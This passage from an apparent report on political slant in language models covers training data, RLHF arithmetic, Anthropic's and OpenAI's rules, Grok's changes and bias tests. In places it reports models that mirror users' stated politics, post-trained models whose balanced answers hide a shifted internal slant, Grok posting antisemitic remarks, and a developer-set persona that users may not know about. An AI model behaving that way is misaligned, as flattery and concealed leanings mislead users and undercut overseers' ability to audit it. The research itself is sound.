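A developer's obligation to respect publishers' wishes conflicts here with its obligation to be impartial. Excluding publishers who don't want their text used is fair to them, but more of the remaining text then comes from those who most want to reach a wide audience, including governments with a message to spread. A developer could pay independent publishers for access or give less weight to state-controlled outlets, but either step is a deliberate editorial choice.

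### Experiments that change the text

Audits show what text goes into a model but not how that text affects it, so researchers test the effect by continuing an existing model's pretraining on chosen text and comparing the results. Feng, Park and colleagues did this with partisan text in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), measuring changes in the models' stances and in their performance on later tasks. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the models picked up the political biases of their training text and carried them into tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation. Slanted training text can therefore affect which posts a moderation system flags.

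Waight and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled version with Llama 2, an openly available model that had seen little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text: news that the state had scripted, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. They then gave every copy the same standard English post-training. Almost 80% of the time, a copy trained on just 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the copy trained on ordinary web pages answered that it was, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

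Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They trained copies of two Qwen3 models on 52,304 matched articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopaedia from xAI, which makes Grok. They then had simulated left-wing and right-wing users argue with each copy. The smaller model's Wikipedia copy was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's, while its Grokipedia copy was 1.2 points less likely. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points in the Wikipedia copy and 0.1 in the Grokipedia copy.

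Because the copies differed only in their training text, these experiments are good evidence that text can cause slant, but weaker evidence of how much it causes in commercial chatbots. The researchers added a concentrated dose of one kind of text to an existing model, whereas a company mixes such text with trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training.

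### Separating text from later training

Other evidence suggests that most of the slant people notice in chatbots comes from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of three model families on questions from US election surveys. All three pretrained versions were near the political centre, whereas the post-trained ones were close to strong Democrats. They concluded that post-training creates the partisan lean or greatly amplifies it.

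Ceron and colleagues read the evidence differently. They compared the stances in training text with those of the resulting models across eight policy areas and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match was already strong in most of the pretrained models. They note that pretrained models follow instructions poorly and so give weak, inconsistent answers. This could explain part of the disagreement, since a model that answers almost at random will also land near the centre.

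However, the correlation is less informative than it looks, because it rests on eight policy areas and the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96. A model would therefore resemble a dataset it had never trained on nearly as closely as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their result does not establish cause. They also found that OLMo 3's post-training data was more lopsided than its pretraining text, which fits Aldahoul and colleagues' account. The post-training data had 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one at one stage and 4.5 at another.

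Both accounts may be partly right. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers artificially strengthened an internal pattern linked to progressive advocacy in the pretrained and post-trained versions of one model. The pretrained version started writing progressive advocacy, but the post-trained version kept giving balanced answers, even though its internal political score had shifted by the same amount. Post-training had changed that model's answers without removing the underlying political associations. If other models work the same way, the training text supplies the associations, and the ratings and written principles used later largely determine which of them users see, so a balanced answer would be poor evidence that the text was balanced.

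### Differences by language and by the maker's region

People who use the same chatbot in different languages can get answers with different slants. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between that model's passages for and against the position, so they didn't have to define the political centre.

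Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model accounted for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and two languages that differed on one topic could agree or swap places on another. Systematic variation was only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% was variation among answers to the ten differently worded prompts within each combination, so a single answer is weak evidence of a model's position in any language.

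The models also resembled one another. The average pattern of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. Overlapping web text or similar post-training could explain this, but the researchers had no access to the training data. Some of the resemblance could also come from the translations, since every model received the same translated phrases. Swapping one phrase for a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

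Waight and colleagues link the slant more firmly to training text. Their raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, after translation into a common language. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, and on other questions about half the time. The researchers also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. Both results held on the newest models available at publication. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, but together with the Llama 2 experiment it makes state-controlled text a likely cause. Post-training alone would not easily explain why the slant follows press freedom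 across so many countries.

A model's leanings also vary with where its maker is based. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without asking for opinions. In a separate conversation, each model rated how positive its own description was. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

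Buyl and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Amayuelas and colleagues' finding that the choice of model matters little, but the two studies measured different things. Opinions of national leaders depend more obviously on a maker's country than opinions of public transport do, and Amayuelas and colleagues included no Russian or Arab models. Neither study can separate the effects of training text from those of later training. Buyl and colleagues infer that design choices must matter as well as language, but those choices include both text selection and post-training, and the team did not try to identify the causes. Their paper's title is stronger than its evidence, because a model can resemble its makers' society without anyone at the company having put their own views into it.

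### Whether a corpus could be neutral

A neutral corpus, or body of training text, would need a standard for how much of each view to include. One candidate is to include each view in proportion to how much people have written expressing it. This keeps the tilt toward wealthy and literate writers that Neuman pointed out, and it favours governments that publish in bulk. It also requires decisions about whether to count every copy of an article or only one, and whether to count text that its publisher has withdrawn.

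Another option is to give each group a share of the training text that matches its share of the people alive. That would be fairer to people who write little, but developers would have to repeat the little text available. Repeating Uyghur pages, for example, would also repeat material from the state outlets that supply more than a sixth of them.

A corpus could instead follow the evidence, with more text supporting well-established claims and less supporting discredited ones. This is the best standard for questions of fact, but somebody would still have to judge the evidence, and a model needs some exposure to false beliefs to recognise and correct them. The standard doesn't work for questions of value, because no amount of evidence can determine the right ratio of essays for and against letting sixteen-year-olds vote.

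These standards conflict, so no corpus can satisfy them all. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that there is "no truly general-purpose corpus", and Ceron and colleagues argue that developers should document what is in their text instead of pursuing a neutrality they may never reach. Documentation would help because outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial model's slant comes from its training text without knowing what that text was.

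A developer could also set a more modest goal than a neutral corpus and include enough good writing from each side for the model to learn both cases well. A model trained on ten thousand good essays for letting sixteen-year-olds vote and two thousand against can probably argue either side competently, and later training can address the imbalance. With only three essays against, it would probably argue that side badly, even if its developer firmly told it to be fair. Even this more modest goal may not be possible in a language whose speakers could not safely publish one side's arguments.

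## How ratings, fine-tuning and written instructions tilt a model

After pretraining, a model can continue an essay for votes at sixteen as easily as one against, but it has not yet been taught which kind of answer to give users. Example answers, ratings, written principles and the system prompt can each introduce slant later, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the raters happened to agree.

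### Example answers

Developers call training on example answers supervised fine-tuning. The procedure resembles pretraining, but it uses far less text, and people choose that text much more carefully. If the example answers about the voting age set out both sides, the model learns to do the same, but if most of them conclude that sixteen-year-olds deserve the vote, it learns that conclusion along with the format.

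Fine-tuning on examples may do more to fix a model's values than the ratings that follow. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces the values that models express through each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning set those values, and standard preference training changed them little afterwards. This is probably because the two answers in an ordinary pair seldom take different sides, so a rater who picks the clearer one reveals no political preference. When the researchers used pairs of answers with a controlled difference in values, preference training could reshape the model's values, and the result depended on the algorithm.

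### From paired ratings to a reward model

Suppose answer A argues for lowering the voting age, answer B argues against, both are well written, and 60% of raters prefer A. The reward model has to turn such choices into a score for each answer. Developers usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

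Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The odds of a rater preferring A are therefore exp(r_A − r_B), so only the gap between the scores matters. A 60% preference for A means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, which give a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The gap depends on how the raters split, not why. It would be 0.41 if every rater were nearly indifferent and picked A six times in ten, but also if six in ten raters firmly supported votes at sixteen and the other four firmly opposed them. The formula treats both cases as a small difference in quality, although the second is a political dispute. The reward model then scores answers that no rater has seen, so a preference raters showed on one topic can affect its scores on others.

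### How a 60% majority can become 98%

Developers next train the chatbot to earn high scores. A model that chased the score alone could end up producing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The training aims to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The number β sets how heavily drift counts. The model that does best on this objective has a simple form:

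new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can see why this formula is the optimum by treating its right-hand side as a target model. With some algebra, the objective becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and the target. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the objective is highest when the new model equals the target.

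When two answers are compared, Z cancels out, so the new odds of A against B are the old odds times exp(gap/β). In the voting-age example, that factor is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the raters' split. If β is 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. The table applies the same arithmetic to other majorities and assumes that A and B are the only possible answers.

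| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A: β = 1, equal start | Model gives A: β = 0.1, equal start | Model gives A: β = 0.1, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 14% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 86% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

The last column shows that the starting model still matters. With a starting share of 10% and β at 1, a 60% majority would lift A only to 14%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this as a built-in bias of the method. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings.) Even with β at 1, the trained model matches the raters only if the starting model was evenly split. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero no matter how much raters like it. Replacing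 the KL penalty with another measure of drift does not remove the bias, because the bias comes from comparing the new model with a starting model at all.

Real training may stop well short of the formula's optimum, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Developers also often want a model to favor the majority answer more strongly than its raters do. If 60% of raters pick the right date for a battle, the model should give that date every time, not six times in ten. Applying the same procedure to a dispute about values is a problem because the other 40% have made no mistake.

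Matching the raters exactly would not be fair either. A chatbot that argued for letting sixteen-year-olds vote to six users in ten, and against it to the other four, would match the panel's split, but each user would still get a one-sided essay. A better remedy is to include a balanced answer among the choices and ask raters which answer is fairest and most accurate, instead of which one they agree with.

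### Experiments that vary the mix of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured amplification directly. They took US survey questions on which two groups' majorities disagreed, such as 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three pretrained models, each with seven or eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), in five ways.

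Every route began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then added DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Others added GRPO, which has the model produce several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the rest. Still others used both, in either order.

To score a model, the researchers counted how many of its answers matched each group's majority. If 140 answers matched the Democratic majority and 60 matched the Republican majority, the model's score would be 0.7. If the training set was 60% Democratic, the amplification would be 0.1. All five routes amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of the training questions. On questions that the training hadn't covered, the models still moved toward the group with more answers in the training set, but less far, and they moved little further once that group's share passed about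 70%.

Supervised fine-tuning alone also amplified the imbalance, so the reward formula can't be the whole explanation. Training routes that ended in GRPO amplified it least, and those that ended in DPO were among the worst. The researchers suggest that GRPO has less effect once most of a model's sampled answers agree, because it learns from the differences between them, whereas DPO keeps making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Letting the models reason before answering brought the scores close to the proportions in the training data. That is encouraging for current chatbots, many of which reason before they answer, although a model that matches its training data will still reproduce any imbalance in it.

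The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and the training data was almost entirely political opinion. Commercial post-training mixes such material with coding, mathematics and much else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that amplification happens and that the choice of method affects it, but weaker evidence of how much amplification remains in a finished product.

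### Who the raters are and what their ratings reward

Little is publicly known about who rates answers for today's commercial models. The best-known evidence is indirect and comes from older models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared those models with US opinion surveys. Some models tuned with human feedback leaned left, and the models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people over 65. A young, liberal panel of raters would produce such a mismatch, but other steps in training could too. Liu and colleagues drew their questions from the same survey data.

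A political tilt can appear even when raters aren't thinking about politics. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested openly available reward models on paired left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and all of them favoured the left. The researchers then removed explicitly political content from four datasets and used them to train new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. These models gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases.

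This result shows that a company could sincerely ask its raters to judge only accuracy and still end up with a reward model that scores one side's statements higher. It doesn't prove that left-leaning statements are truer, because a reward model may respond to vocabulary or style that goes with truth in its training data, or to associations left over from pretraining.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and claims that this bias is inevitable. It cites many studies that found mild to strong left-leaning bias in leading models, as well as some that found a smaller lean or stances that varied by topic. But a lean can be common without being inevitable. Gab, a conservative social media company, has fine-tuned a chatbot called Arya that gives conservative answers to nearly every question on two political quizzes. At most, a left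 lean could be inevitable in models trained for particular aims, such as avoiding offence, and companies choose those aims.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which reports the Arya result, recommends recruiting raters from a wider range of political, geographic and demographic backgrounds. (Brookings is a research organisation in Washington.) This would help, but the arithmetic above suggests it would not be enough. If a panel splits 52 to 48 between two answers, the model can still give the preferred one 69% of the time when β is 0.1 and the starting odds are equal. An evenly split panel produces no reward gap, so the model keeps any lean it already had. Diverse raters are more useful for showing where people disagree, if developers record the disagreement instead of averaging it into one score.

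### The character traits Anthropic trains for

Companies also shape political answers on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", in which reinforcement learning rewards Claude for responses that come closer to a written list of traits. Anthropic published several traits it had used since early 2024. All aim at even-handedness, and each also contains a value judgment that someone could reasonably reject.

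One trait is to avoid "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views" and material for political advertising or propaganda. Someone has to decide how much persuasion counts as "unduly" altering people's views. Even if Claude turned down advertising requests from every party, a party that can afford copywriters would lose less than one that can't.

Another trait is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues on which "reasonable people can disagree". Claude can still be firm on other issues, which seems right, but deciding which issues qualify is a moral and political judgment. Two centuries ago, for example, many educated people would have said that reasonable people could disagree about slavery.

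Another trait is answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This target is sensible for an American audience but odd for a socialist in Chile or a monarchist in Nepal, who may find that an answer halfway between the two American parties is still far to one side. The target also concerns how the model appears, so if one party denies a well-established fact, a model that states the fact plainly may seem to belong to the other.

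One of Anthropic's traits for Claude is to offer information instead of opinions on topics such as "abortion rights", gun control and social justice. Opponents of abortion rarely describe the question as one of rights, so the wording of this neutrality rule slightly favors the other side. Another trait is to respect the importance of "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". People who regard some traditions as unjust may not want a chatbot to respect them, and conservatives may ask why tradition needed a special mention.

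The trait most open to dispute is "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives", which puts a user's right to be left alone above the good that a challenge might do. Many teachers would disagree, as would many people who are glad they changed their minds. But Anthropic's choice is probably safer for a system that talks to millions of people who didn't ask to be taught.

Anthropic also lists ideals with the opposite effect. Claude should be able to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms the people who hold them would recognise and support. A model that does this well will sometimes produce persuasive rhetoric, so the training has to balance these aims. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it revises the traits regularly. Publishing them is valuable because it lets outsiders find problems like these.

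### OpenAI's Model Spec on contested topics

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A major revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover.

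The model should approach questions on contested topics objectively by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what they seem to want to hear. Someone who asks for an essay in favour of votes at sixteen should therefore get it, while someone who only sounds like a supporter should get the same balanced answer as anyone else. This guards against mirroring users' politics, which Fisher and colleagues called reflective neutrality.

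A rule's level of authority determines how firmly it binds. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the October version of OpenAI's Model Spec with August's, describes five levels. No instruction in a conversation can override a top-level rule, and only OpenAI can set second-level rules. Developers can change third-level rules, and users can lift fourth-level rules by explicit instruction. Fifth-level rules, called guidelines, give way whenever the context makes a different wish clear.

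The October 2025 version from OpenAI (2025) placed objectivity on the fourth level. The model was to follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it was to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it was to say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When a topic had several sides, it was to give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

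That last phrase combines evidence, which is a good guide to how much space a factual claim deserves, with acceptance, which is a poor guide on moral questions. Using acceptance gives the most space to whatever most people already think, and OpenAI did not specify whose acceptance counts. For example, in a country where few people support letting sixteen-year-olds vote, a model would present the case for it fairly but briefly.

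OpenAI instructed the model to discuss polarising topics rather than refuse, writing that refusal is itself a kind of agenda because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Fisher and colleagues make the same argument. The instruction was only a guideline, so it could be overridden more easily than the rule on objectivity. Users could also ask the model to persuade them. If someone wrote that taxes are bad and invited the model to change their mind, OpenAI counted declining to try as a violation.

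Developers had wide freedom too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say that it does not. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. The company gave people using its own ChatGPT more protection than people using the same model on another company's website. It barred third-party customisation within ChatGPT that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

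In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The 2025 version had the same weakness on contested topics. OpenAI's example of a question with no valid opposing view was whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which has an obvious answer. A question such as whether prisoners should be allowed to vote would have tested the rule.

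Models also don't always follow written rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of an earlier version of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own. The figures combine results from across the document, so they don't show how often the models break its rules on politics. In October 2026, OpenAI still acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

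### Changes to Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok is the clearest case of an owner changing a model's politics in public. In July 2025, a user of the social network X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered the same question with low fertility rates.

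According to Brookings, The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that the answers had moved right on more than half of them, especially on government and the economy. Brookings thinks fine-tuning was the most likely cause. A sudden change could equally have come from the system prompt, and in July xAI did add an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X, and xAI deleted the instruction.

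That instruction was mildly worded, and taken literally it didn't permit anything Grok then wrote. A short sentence in a prompt can trigger associations that a model learned in pretraining, and its author cannot easily predict which. Correcting the answers that an owner notices also does not give a model a consistent new outlook. Grok's wider shift was uneven: it moved right on one political quiz that Brookings used, but still came out on the left on another, as an "establishment liberal".

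Other attempts at steering had similarly mixed results. Gab's Arya was reliably conservative, but it changed its answer between attempts on 42.5% of the questions and sometimes garbled the answer options. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a few outlets, all conservative, but still scored as liberal on both quizzes. Choosing the chatbot's sources apparently did little to change the underlying model's political leaning.

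These techniques favour neither the right nor the left, so a company could also use them to make a progressive chatbot. Musk's remarks made the change at xAI visible, but if a company changed its rating guidelines or example answers without publishing them, the public would see no record of the change.

### Whether training removes a slant or hides it

Training for neutrality may remove a model's slant or only teach the model not to show it. In the experiment in *The Neutral Mask*, a post-trained model kept giving balanced answers while its internal political score shifted, which suggests that a model's answers may not reveal its slant. When Brookings gave chatbots a political quiz, most at first declined to state a preference or hedged, then picked an answer after one or two reminders to choose from the list. The mainstream chatbots that answered mostly leaned left. A forced choice on a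 quiz is an unnatural test, but it shows that a chatbot can be reluctant to express a lean and still have one.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove political slants they had introduced themselves. They took eleven copies of a Llama model, whose answers ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and trained each one further on different mixes of Republican and Democratic answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set, with 40% to 60% from each side, brought every copy to equal agreement with the two parties. With DPO, a balanced set left the copies close to where they had started, and the most slanted ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach equal agreement. With GRPO, some copies did not reach it on any mix.

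Balanced preference data may therefore do very little to correct a slanted model, and supervised fine-tuning on new example answers looks like the better tool. But supervised fine-tuning was also among the methods that amplified imbalances most, so a developer who relies on it has to get the balance of the examples nearly right.

Models trained to the middle could still be moved away from it. The researchers tried to change the preferences of their Llama copies with several interventions, some applied while the model was running and others that altered its internal numbers. One intervention of the first kind, which they call an override, had an average flip rate of 58% in copies that two stages of training had kept neutral, and 2% in copies that both stages had pushed toward Republican answers. Copies whose later training had reversed an earlier preference were also easier to flip. This is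 partly to be expected, because a model with no firm preference needs only a small push. "Neutral" here meant agreeing with each party about equally often, which is different from explaining both parties' views. Even so, a company that has trained its model to the middle should not assume that it will stay there after an operator's prompt or a customer's extra training.

Slants can also spread from one model to another. Liu and colleagues used distillation, a common way to make cheap models, to train smaller models on the output of their slanted ones. The smaller models picked up the slanted models' preferences even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions, so a check of that material for political content would have found nothing to remove.

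A model's hidden slant may do no harm when someone asks about the voting age and gets a fair account of both sides. It matters more in tasks where no rule about balance applies, such as summarising a long debate, choosing which of forty comments to show first or drafting a reference for a party activist. Developers who train for balance mostly on direct political questions have the least reason to be confident about tasks like these.

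## How political slant is tested and what the tests find

To test a chatbot for political slant, researchers must choose what to ask it and who will judge the answers. Both choices can change the result so much that OpenAI's models ranked as the most slanted in one 2026 test and the most neutral in another.

### Political quizzes

Many early tests gave chatbots quizzes written for people. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, presents 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and none for people who are undecided. The answers place a person on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

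Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given this quiz to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an answer, and the fourth did so once. They read 100 responses, from ten models, that didn't pick one of the four answers, and 63% of these gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore replaced the kind of answer a user would probably have received with one that only a tester would demand. The two GPT-4 models mostly refused to choose even when the prompt claimed that the asker would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

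The forced answers were also unstable. GPT-3.5 moved further left and became more libertarian when the researchers asked it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition. Rewording the question could move a model further on the chart than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. When asked to write something like a blog post with a clear stance, it switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions and never switched the other way. Röttger and colleagues concluded that testers should imitate what people do with chatbots and limit their claims to the situation they tested.

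Newer models' scores also depend on how the test is given. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports results for eight models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. On average, most of the models still scored as left-libertarian, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly affected their scores. An average over hundreds of versions is more trustworthy than a single run, but it still only describes how a model answers quizzes.

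A model's quiz score also depends on the politics the user claims to have. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions that divide American voters. When the prompt gave no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

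Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treat an unidentified person asking survey questions as an academic who wants a liberal answer. When asked what such a person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. A weakness of the experiment is that the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model might interpret as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican would. Under either interpretation, the score is not a fixed property of the model. The lean toward Democrats still matters because most people who ask a chatbot about politics don't state their party first.

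### OpenAI's test with charged questions

OpenAI rejected quizzes as too narrow when it designed its own test. According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), staff wrote about 500 questions on 100 American political and cultural topics, with five wordings per topic ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. The wordings at the two ends are charged prompts, meaning they take a side or express strong feeling. One asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart says that the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. Under this test, a model may follow the user's tone, but its facts and coverage of the issue should stay neutral.

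A grader, which is a model that scores another model's answers, then gave each answer a mark from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and told it to look for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- repeating and amplifying the user's slanted language
- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
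- refusing a political question without a good reason

The first three were the most common. The earlier models GPT-4o and o3 had worst scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The size of that improvement is hard to judge because even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. For example, if the best possible score were 0.05, a fall from 0.10 to 0.07 would remove 60% of the avoidable bias.

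The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This could be because the models lean left and agree too readily with liberal users, but the liberal questions may also have been more provocative, since the two sets are not closely matched. For instance, the mildly liberal question about the border asks why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the mildly conservative one asks about the costs of an open border.

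OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. That share is the product of two others:

share of all answers that are biased = share that are political × share of political answers that are biased

OpenAI says its rate of biased answers, 0.01% of all answers, is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare, but its post doesn't say how rare. If one answer in 100 is political, that rate means one political answer in 100 is biased. If one in 1,000 is political, one political answer in ten is biased, and if one in 10,000 is political, every political answer could be biased.

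The figure is a fair measure of how often a typical user encounters political bias, since most people ask about subjects like recipes or code, but it is very weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats someone who asks about the voting age. At this rate, a service that gave a billion answers a day could still give up to 100,000 biased ones.

### Anthropic's paired requests

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that uses pairs of opposing requests. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of letting people vote at sixteen, and the other for an essay against it. The test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and use of evidence.

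Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. A high score doesn't require balance within each answer. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, in 46% of its responses, and Grok 4 did so in only 34%. Two equally one-sided essays pass, as they should if that is what the users asked for. The test therefore measures whether a model treats requests equally, not whether the model itself has a political slant.

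The percentages allow only a rough comparison between companies, because Anthropic ran its Claude models with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. Some of the gap between Claude and GPT-5 could therefore come from the set-up, although Gemini scored highest without such a prompt.

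To check the grader, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, which is close to the average score of the six models, they would both pass 81% of pairs and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. On that assumption, the two models agreed 10 percentage points more often than expected by chance, and the human graders 3 points more often.

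That makes models more consistent graders than people, but not necessarily more accurate ones. Two models trained on similar text and similar ratings can miss the same things, and people may disagree because a Democrat and a Republican notice different things in the same essay. The models also disagreed with each other, and Anthropic reports in an appendix on a sample of 250 prompts that they differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was only a remark that the issue was complex, not what the user had asked for, while Claude failed such pairs. Claude's reading fits the idea of equal help better, but Llama 4's very low score partly depends on it.

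All of these scores are for 2025 models. Anthropic still covers political even-handedness in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In 2026 it judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 across a group of safety tests that included bias and integrity. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the newer model's results on a similar group as mixed. Verdicts on a group of tests reveal little about political slant, so the best public evidence on 2026 models comes from outside the companies.

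### Judgements by readers and journalists

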